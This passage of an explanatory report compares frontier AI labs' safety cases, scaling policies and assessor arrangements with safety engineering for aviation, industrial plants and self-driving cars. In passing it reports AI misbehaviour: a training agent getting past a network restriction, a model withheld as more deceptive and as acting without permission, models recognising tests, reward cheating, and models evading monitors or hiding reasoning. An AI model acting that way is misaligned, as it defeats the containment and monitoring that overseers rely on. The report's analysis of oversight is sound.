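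Reviewers may not correct the bias. Clymer and colleagues, following Leveson, say that safety arguments often omit important dangers and that reviewers may not notice the omissions. A diagram can make this worse, because it shows how the included claims connect but not which hazards were overlooked. Habli and Kelly, who both worked on GSN at York, warned that such diagrams can create an "illusion of truth".

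Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applied a similar objection to AI companies in 2025. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make the people who write them reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. He wants companies to publish risk reports instead. A company that plans to release a model it considers somewhat dangerous can state in a risk report that the danger is considerable. If it had to write a safety case, the only acceptable conclusion would be that the model is safe enough, and the writers would be under pressure to reach it.

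Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's term for documents that reassure people without protecting them. Their description fits good safety cases, but Greenblatt is worried about what companies in a race would write. The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case had a standard, a budget and four years, and still produced paper safety.

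Buhl and colleagues give a better answer, which is that a company unable to write a convincing case for a very dangerous model should not release it. On this view, a failed safety case is useful because it stops the release. But this works only if someone is able and willing to refuse permission. Without such a person, Greenblatt's risk report is probably the more honest document. The risk case that Clymer and colleagues propose would help either way, because it gives someone else a reason to look for what the developer left out.

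### How sure the authors are

A claim in a safety case is usually either supported or not, whereas a careful reader believes it to some degree. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability and combining them. Suppose that the top claim depends on ten smaller ones, and that the authors are 95 percent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, they should be only

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

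or 60 percent sure that all ten are true. If they don't know how the doubts are related, they can guarantee only 50 percent, because in the worst case the ten doubts of 5 percent add up. To be sure of 95 percent at the top even in that case, they would have to be 99.5 percent sure of each smaller claim.

Doubt about the argument can also be larger than the risk it is about. Suppose that a case concludes that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10 million a year, as in the example by Buhl and colleagues, and that its reviewers are 99 percent sure that the argument is sound. Suppose also that the chance would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. The reviewers should then estimate the risk as

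0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the figure in the document. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent chance of a mistake, so the developer would gain more from having someone attack the argument than from making the model's calculated risk even smaller.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method focuses on these doubts. Authors have to look for defeaters, record how they dealt with each one, and keep going until they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, but the attempt improved the argument. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

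This is probably the best use for such numbers at present. The 95 percent for each claim would be a judgment, so the product of ten such numbers would be a judgment too, not a measurement. But if the developer in the water company example were 98 percent sure of G2 and only 70 percent sure of G4, it would know not to spend more money on puzzles and to pay someone to try to draw out abilities its own testers had missed.

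## Requiring the argument before training and release: what the laboratories' rules say

The operator of a British oil platform may not start work until the regulator accepts its safety case. Frontier AI companies in the United States and Europe face no such rule. They decide for themselves when to argue that a model is safe, who judges the argument and what happens if it fails. In 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop if its safeguards fell behind, while OpenAI began asking for a written argument before training as well as before release.

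### Anthropic replaces a pledge with a report

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was the first frontier AI safety policy, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features that such policies share, a commitment to halt development if the safeguards are not ready in time.

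Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, ended the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for reducing risk, and regular Risk Reports. The reports appear every three to six months, according to the company's announcement, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Outside reviewers see them with few or no redactions and comment publicly on Anthropic's reasoning. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes. The newest version found, 3.4, dates from July.

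The person who led the rewrite defended it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay argues that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work, and that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. GovAI thinks it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow.

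GovAI's point is reasonable, but honesty has a drawback here. In a Risk Report, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous, which is why Ryan Greenblatt prefers such reports to safety cases, but readers can't learn from it what finding would make the company stop. Anthropic can still slow down without a pledge, and it later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But regulators, customers and competitors need to know in advance when a company will stop, and a decision like this gives them no rule to go by.

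### OpenAI's thresholds and its framework for regulators

OpenAI still ties its safeguards to thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's capability High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. OpenAI triggered the stricter rule in September 2026, when it named Astra its first Critical model for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

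The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A nuclear operator cannot relax its standards on the grounds that a plant in another country has worse ones. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI itself checks whether they are met.

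In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with the law in California and the European Union. The document is the most direct evidence of which outside standards OpenAI uses. It cites ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work, and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute. The other standards it names concern information security and privacy. OpenAI therefore did look outside its own industry, but mainly for ways to run an organization. The framework does not mention IEC 61508 or UL 4600, the standards an engineer would use to show that a particular product is safe.

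Parts of the framework still resemble a safety case. OpenAI treats the abilities it finds in a test as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. For each model, it writes down why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, as a safety assessor would ask for on an oil platform.

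OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The assessor would then ask what "acceptable" means, and OpenAI gives no figure. It defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but doesn't say how likely such an incident may be. HSE's limit for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Without a frequency, nobody outside OpenAI can tell when a model's risk exceeds the acceptable level.

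Under OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, most of which the company calls exploratory, a model reaches the second tier when it shows that it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. Such a model might also evade the tests meant to place it in that tier.

Google DeepMind uses the older industries' term, "safety case". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant threshold, and that it was extending this practice to some large internal deployments. Its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro left outside reviewers unsure what the system was and what counted as severe harm, which suggests that using the term guarantees little by itself.

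### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On September 28, eight days after an agent in training got past a network restriction, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training. OpenAI wrote that it should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star".

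The documentation has to cover three subjects, according to a summary by a journalist at the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- **Alignment training.** The team looks for flawed tasks that reward cheating, and tracks whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds, because training against it could teach the model to hide what it is doing.
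- **Containment.** The team strengthens the closed environment, attacks it repeatedly to find gaps, and stores records of the agents' actions so that nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring.** The monitors must catch as much of the known kinds of misbehavior as possible, and the most urgent alerts carry a deadline for a response.

A member of another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. This is the best idea in the guidelines because it guards against the confirmation bias that worried Leveson. It is also close to the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed. But the dissenter works for the same company, and may later need a favor or a promotion from the people whose training run is at stake.

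The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run. This gives a single doubter much more power than under the Preparedness Framework, where the safety group only recommends. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz approves of having many vetoes but would also give them to the board and to technical staff, so that they are not all held at one level of management. An engineer would support this too, because three executives who face the same launch date can all make the same mistake.

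If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert before its deadline, the run pauses automatically. This is sound design, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of the handle. But the rule would not have helped on September 20, because someone began checking the alert within minutes and the delay came afterward.

OpenAI must also prepare to pause every affected run as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate a safety case. A senior leader is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and performance reviews take this into account. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case. After a serious incident, the company publishes its findings and the changes it has made. Safety cases go to internal overseers and auditors, so the public may not have seen a safety case before learning why it failed.

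OpenAI requires the argument before or during training, which partly answers the York researchers' complaint that AI safety arguments come after the model. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment. According to METR's investigation, the July attack on Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, which a safety case about a training run would not obviously have covered. Mowshowitz doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries that people who list the remaining risks will treat the list as complete.

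In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It said its decisions on whether a model's protections are sufficient "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, wording that does not require OpenAI to send them there.

OpenAI has withheld at least one of its own models, scrapping the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. It would be harder to withhold a model that customers want and that only the head of safety opposes.

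### Assessors with a desk but no veto

In November 2026, OpenAI also admitted assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how much an outsider can check. Six people will work inside the company for four months and examine four claims:

1. Training did not give the model a reason to undermine its developers.
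2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims form a small safety argument that depends mostly on the fourth. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving a trace in its reasoning, the absence of observed attempts is much weaker evidence of safety.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must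 involve the company before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage an engineer who thinks a safety case is wrong from contacting the assessors.

The terms protect unfavorable findings, which is more protection than BAE's auditors gave the Nimrod's crews. But OpenAI's executives still decide whether to train or release a model, whereas in a regulated industry the outsider could withhold permission.

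### A checklist from the older industries

Engineers who manage dangerous systems would look for at least five things in such rules. The table covers these five for the two companies whose rules changed most recently.

| Requirement | In the older industries | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessor | IEC 61508 demands a separate organization for the highest safety integrity level | Partly: a dissent from another team, and four outside groups in a pilot | Partly: outside reviews of Risk Reports |
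| Legal duty holder | The operator of the platform or plant | Yes, under California and EU law: two named companies | Yes, but through the law and not the policy |
| Case kept up to date | British offshore operators review theirs thoroughly at least every five years | Yes: affected runs pause, and OpenAI reconsiders model reports every six months | Yes: a new Risk Report every three to six months |
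| Stated risk tolerance | Numerical limits, such as HSE's | No: a size of harm without a probability | No section devoted to it in the 2026 policy |
| Competence requirements | IEC 61508 makes companies ensure that the people responsible are competent | None in the governance framework, which names posts but not qualifications | Partly: the policy covers the choice of outside reviewers |

The companies do best at keeping their safety cases up to date, which they must do because a model can change more in six months than an oil platform does in five years. Google DeepMind would get a "partly" for outside review, because its reviewers had little contact with the company, and a "no" for risk tolerance, based on its Gemini case.

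The first row matters most for a model like Astra. IEC 61508 requires the assessor to be more independent of the designers when a failure could do more damage. A colleague may be enough at the lowest level, while the highest requires another organization. OpenAI requires a dissent written by another team, which would suit the middle of that scale, but this rule applies to models that the company itself rates Critical. The competence row would be the easiest to fix. For example, a laboratory could require whoever writes a dissent to have worked on both training and security, and to have found a serious flaw in a safety argument before.

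### What the law asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on their models and notify the authorities of critical safety incidents. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with the act, and assigns responsibility to its American operating company. In Europe, OpenAI Ireland is responsible for compliance with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they meet the AI Act. The code calls for a framework and, for each covered model, a report.

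These duties continue after release. If the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, it must reassess the risks and update the report as appropriate. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The second exception could leave the old model's report out of date while people are still using the model. OpenAI also reassesses the whole framework at least once a year and publishes material changes within 30 days.

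New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for that law and for the rules in California and the EU. The laws therefore make much of what the companies had already promised mandatory, without setting an acceptable level of risk or requiring a regulator's approval before release. This is still a gain, because California can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework. But the threat of a fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A law that set a minimum standard would remove most of that incentive.

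Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, Mowshowitz reports. OpenAI has also proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom. For the first limit, the test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would play.

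It would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely next words, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator who adopted this measure today would have to rely on each company to say whether the rule applied to it.

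## When testing cannot prove safety: automated driving's path to SOTIF and UL 4600

Makers of self-driving cars had to decide what counts as proof of safety several years before the AI laboratories did. Their cars also rely on machine learning, so engineers could not check the cars' decisions against a written specification. Nor could they prove safety by driving the cars and counting crashes, because that would have taken more driving than anyone could do. The industry wrote new standards instead.

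### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone before their makers could claim they were at least as safe as human drivers. They treated each mile as an independent trial. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of a mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of n miles without a death is Rⁿ.

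A clean record is convincing if cars as deadly as human drivers would rarely produce one. For 95 percent confidence, they should do so at most 5 percent of the time:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R).

With F = 0.0000000109, this gives

n ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Human drivers would cause an average of three deaths over about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without killing anyone. Human drivers would cause an average of only 0.014 deaths over that distance, so Google's record was almost no evidence that its cars were safe.

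The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes a perfect record. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the answers to two harder questions:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than human drivers', after a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
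| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than human drivers' (with an 80 percent chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

If the cars were only 5 percent safer than people, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo had all based their estimates on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This inaccuracy matters for a car much safer than a human driver, since it would have few fatal crashes to count. It hardly affects the examples in the table, which involve dozens of deaths, and the 275 million figure doesn't use the bell curve.

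Derek Jones, a software engineer, raised a more practical objection on a mailing list for safety engineers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400. His arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before releasing its cars to the public, and a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released them.

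### What a clean record can support

Software engineers had reached the same conclusion about aircraft more than 20 years earlier. They were working with the limit regulators set for catastrophic failures, a one in a billion chance per flight hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing until a single failure occurred would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

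Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer who knew nothing else about a program should conclude from a clean record. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion more, it must first run a billion hours without failing.

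Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help much either, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. In the testing of one command and control system, increasing the running time nearly twelvefold raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so the count of failure-free hours should start again after each repair.

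A developer who already knows something about the system can get by with less testing. As an invented example, suppose a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or three times more dangerous, and its engineers are 90 percent sure it is safer. After 50 million miles without a death, they can be about 98 percent sure. Had they started at 50 percent, they would have reached only 83 percent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues developed a cautious version of this reasoning for self-driving cars in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020). They found that limited prior knowledge can support useful claims, though some safety targets remain too high to verify.

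The 90 percent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that good development methods, independent versions of the same program and mathematical proofs, even together, fell well short of what the most critical systems needed. IEC 61508, the successor to the aviation engineers' approach in other industries, has the same gap. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still disagreed about what failure rate its recommended practices achieve. In the same article, they suggested that society could accept a less demanding target at the start of a system's life, as long as people treated this as a political decision about risk and did not stretch the evidence to hide it.

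### A car that works as built

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, dates from 2011. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. They then apply stricter methods to the parts whose malfunction would be most dangerous.

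This works well for malfunctions such as an airbag firing on the highway, but badly when an undamaged, correctly wired camera running its approved program mistakes a white truck for bright sky. The program is doing what its training led it to do, so there is no malfunction to analyze. The rating of hazards also relies on the driver to take control, and a driverless car has none. McDermid and colleagues write that safety engineers had until then assumed that a system working as intended is safe, and that the car industry had perhaps overlooked the issue.

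### SOTIF and the situations nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 fills this gap. A first version appeared in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while an assistance feature steers.

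Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are features of a situation that set off a dangerous reaction by the car. Low sun is one if it blinds the camera, and a neighboring country's road signs may be another. McDermid and colleagues suggest asking whether a car that learned to drive in Germany would meet French signs that look the same but mean something different, or that are a different size, which changes how early the car can read them.

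The standard divides all situations into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car ahead brakes gently on a dry road | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
| Unknown | An odd carnival float that the car would avoid anyway | A dangerous situation that no engineer has imagined or seen |

Engineers must shrink both hazardous groups. They reduce the known one by improving the sensors or the software, or by preventing the car from driving in the hazardous conditions. They reduce the unknown one by searching for new situations in simulations, on test tracks and on public roads. When the remaining risk is low enough, they may release the car.

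Finding unknown hazardous situations is slow when each one is rare. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown kinds, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. Together they produce one dangerous encounter every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives 10 million miles will meet about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. If the engineers fix all 95 perfectly, the cars will still have a dangerous encounter about every 110,000 miles. SOTIF defines what engineers should look for, but it can't make the search affordable, and a company still has to judge when it has looked long enough.

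### UL 4600 and the argument for a driverless car

In April 2020, the American standards organization Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, which requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The safety case must cover the whole vehicle and its life on the road, including maintenance, data, and what happens when the car meets something outside its operational design domain.

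UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case must address, along with common mistakes. Reviewers can use the list to spot a missing topic, which partly answers the complaint that safety arguments omit dangers. An assessor independent of the development team then checks the argument.

UL 4600 doesn't specify how many miles a car must drive or how many deaths per mile are acceptable, and it leaves the choice of sensors and software to the manufacturer. This flexibility lets the standard cover technology that changes quickly. But two companies could both follow it and accept very different levels of risk, so governments would have to set any limit on that risk.

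The most useful part of UL 4600 for frontier AI may be its safety performance indicators. The company attaches measurements to claims in its safety case and keeps measuring after release. If the safety case claims that a car will illegally pass a stopped school bus at most once in 10 million miles, the company counts how often its cars do so. A higher rate would mean the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt, and the company would have to fix the car or revise the argument.

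### Tempe, 2018

On March 18, 2018, a prototype Uber self-driving Volvo killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. But it kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross into its path. Uber's designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

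The system detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it was programmed to wait one second before responding. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the Uber system was driving. The only remaining safeguard was the human supervisor, who was looking at her phone.

An analysis limited to malfunctions would have found little here, since the software behaved as Uber had written it. SOTIF covers the case well. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk, a situation ordinary enough that Uber could have listed it without road testing. An engineer using STPA would also look for the one-second delay, because it made a correct command come too late.

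UL 4600 would have helped less directly, because it covers vehicles without a human supervisor and Uber was testing with one. But a safety case for the test program would have had to claim that the supervisor would notice what the software missed. Uber's managers could have checked that claim by reviewing recordings of the drivers, which they rarely did.

### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car made the maneuver its designers had chosen for minor collisions, pulling over and dragging her about 20 feet.

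Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do after a collision, because a stopped car blocks traffic. Here it was the most dangerous thing the car could have done, because a pedestrian hit by another vehicle was trapped underneath. A human driver who had felt that impact would have got out to look. Most engineers would probably have put this scenario in the unknown group, although a team asking when pulling over might do harm could have found it.

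California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A low crash rate could not have saved Cruise, because regulators also needed to trust its account of each crash.

In August 2026, another vehicle struck a pedestrian in Dallas and threw the person into the path of an empty robotaxi run by Alphabet's Waymo. The pedestrian died (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). Waymo and the Dallas police said the robotaxi had slowed down. The whole industry knew about this kind of situation from the San Francisco crash, but a car may still not have time to avoid a known hazard.

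### What 271 million miles show

Waymo now has enough data to put RAND's calculation to use. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, and at the pace of the previous months they must have passed 275 million in July. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
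|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a death or serious injury over that distance, and Waymo had about three. Chance can't explain a difference this large. Waymo did least well in rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

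Waymo did the analysis itself, and its choices affect the result. It raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32 percent never reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent instead of 82. The comparison also leaves out freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. That adjustment is reasonable, because human injury crashes are more than three times as frequent in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The company uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes their identification numbers so that other researchers can repeat the work. Quartz (2026) reported that the research has passed peer review, but that analysts noted the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

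The data on deaths are much weaker. Waymo's main comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't answer RAND's question. RAND's benchmark also covers freeways, trucks and motorcycles, and counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Counting every fatal crash that involved a robotaxi against it would be a harder test than RAND's. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would still need more than 40 years to measure its death rate to within 20 percent.

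The miles were also driven by many versions of the software. Waymo changes its system often, and Littlewood and Strigini would ask how much of the record still applies to the latest version. Waymo treats the crash data as a check after the fact and relies on its safety case to decide whether the cars are ready. In effect, cities accepted a limited risk at first and let the evidence accumulate on their streets. Kalra and Paddock had recommended pilot studies of this kind, with rules that regulators could revise as they learned.

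### Hazards that the crash rate leaves out

Some failures hardly affect the number of crashes. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times in less than one school year. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update the software. Another car did the same on January 12, after a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt, according to the NTSB. The bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

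None of this appears in a table of injuries, but a performance indicator like those UL 4600 calls for would have caught it early. The incident also shows why the system boundary has to include the remote assistants. The car had stopped and requested guidance, and an assistant gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB published these facts before finishing its investigation, so it is unclear what the assistant could see.

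A fleet of cars that shares one program can also fail everywhere at once, and average crash rates do not measure how bad that could be. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked streets at the same time and the company had to suspend its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Human drivers would also have struggled without traffic lights, but each would have made a separate decision.

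The collision in KQED's headline happened in January 2026 near a school in Santa Monica, and the child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Waymo said that a computer model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Comparing the car with a human driver is sensible, but regulators would want to examine the model before accepting the comparison.

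### The rules in 2026

Standards bodies are still adapting vehicle safety standards to machine learning. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends the approach of ISO 26262 and SOTIF to a vehicle's AI components, including their training data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO publishes when an industry needs guidance before experts have agreed on a full standard, and ISO must review it after three years. McDermid and colleagues observe that the established safety model is proving hard to adapt quickly enough, even for computer vision in self-driving cars.

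Governments differ on who should check the argument. American federal regulators do not approve a driverless system before it goes on the road, but they can investigate crashes and press for recalls. California requires permits. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, such vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027. United Nations vehicle regulators set a target of mid-2026 for a global regulation. Their drafts combined a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management and reporting from vehicles in use.

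### What frontier AI could take from the cars

The car industry faced the argument that AI is different and found it partly right. ISO 26262 did not fit a system that could be dangerous without malfunctioning, so engineers wrote SOTIF and UL 4600, but they kept the safety case, the operational design domain and the independent assessor. McDermid and colleagues see a resemblance to the AI laboratories' work, since tests for dangerous capabilities also measure what a model can do when it works as built.

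The laboratories could adopt performance indicators now. If OpenAI had claimed in a safety case that its staff could stop a job within 30 minutes of a serious alert, the slow response on September 20 would have disproved the claim, regardless of what the agent did in the meantime.

Laboratories have an advantage over carmakers because they can run software tests quickly and in parallel. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent takes a forbidden action less than once in a million tasks, a laboratory must run about three million tasks without observing any such action. If each task takes a minute, 10,000 copies of the agent can finish in five hours. Butler and Finelli found a similar exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested much faster than they operate in service.

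However, they also pointed out that someone has to decide whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that once computers had made long tests practical, doubts shifted to whether the test setup and the judge could be trusted. Three million clean results are weaker evidence than they appear if the AI judge misses one forbidden action in ten. The tests must also resemble real use, which is harder to achieve when models recognize tests. Attackers add to the difficulty because they search for the one request that works, whereas a car meets most of its hazards by chance.

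Waymo's evidence depends on three other things that general-purpose AI mostly lacks:

- **A defined domain.** Waymo can restrict its cars to mapped streets in particular cities. A hospital could restrict its agent in the same way, but the developer of a public chatbot can't.
- **A human benchmark.** Police records show how often people crash. No comparable records show how often human engineers delete live databases by mistake, although companies could collect them. For helping a novice build a weapon, the benchmark would be what the novice could do without the model, and researchers have to estimate that from small experiments.
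- **Exposure data.** Crashes mean little without the number of miles. A count of AI incidents similarly needs a count of conversations, tasks or hours of agent work, broken down by what the model had access to.

Regulators could fairly easily require AI companies to report how much their systems are used, since the companies already record much of this data for billing. Researchers could calculate crash rates for driverless cars because federal rules required crash reports and companies such as Waymo supplied the number of miles driven.

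Even good data would only show whether the smaller risks are acceptable. The public can tolerate a few serious crashes while a fleet's engineers learn, and Waymo's statistics are convincing because they include roughly 180 injury crashes. For an accident that could kill thousands of people, RAND's formula requires a long period of operation without a single such accident, and an AI model that changes every few months is never in use long enough to provide it.

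## Learning from accidents and from the organization behind them

Researchers can use federal crash reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but crash counts do not explain why the crashes happened. Aviation has the most developed system for explaining accidents, and it also collects reports of mistakes that almost caused one.

### How aviation learns from mistakes

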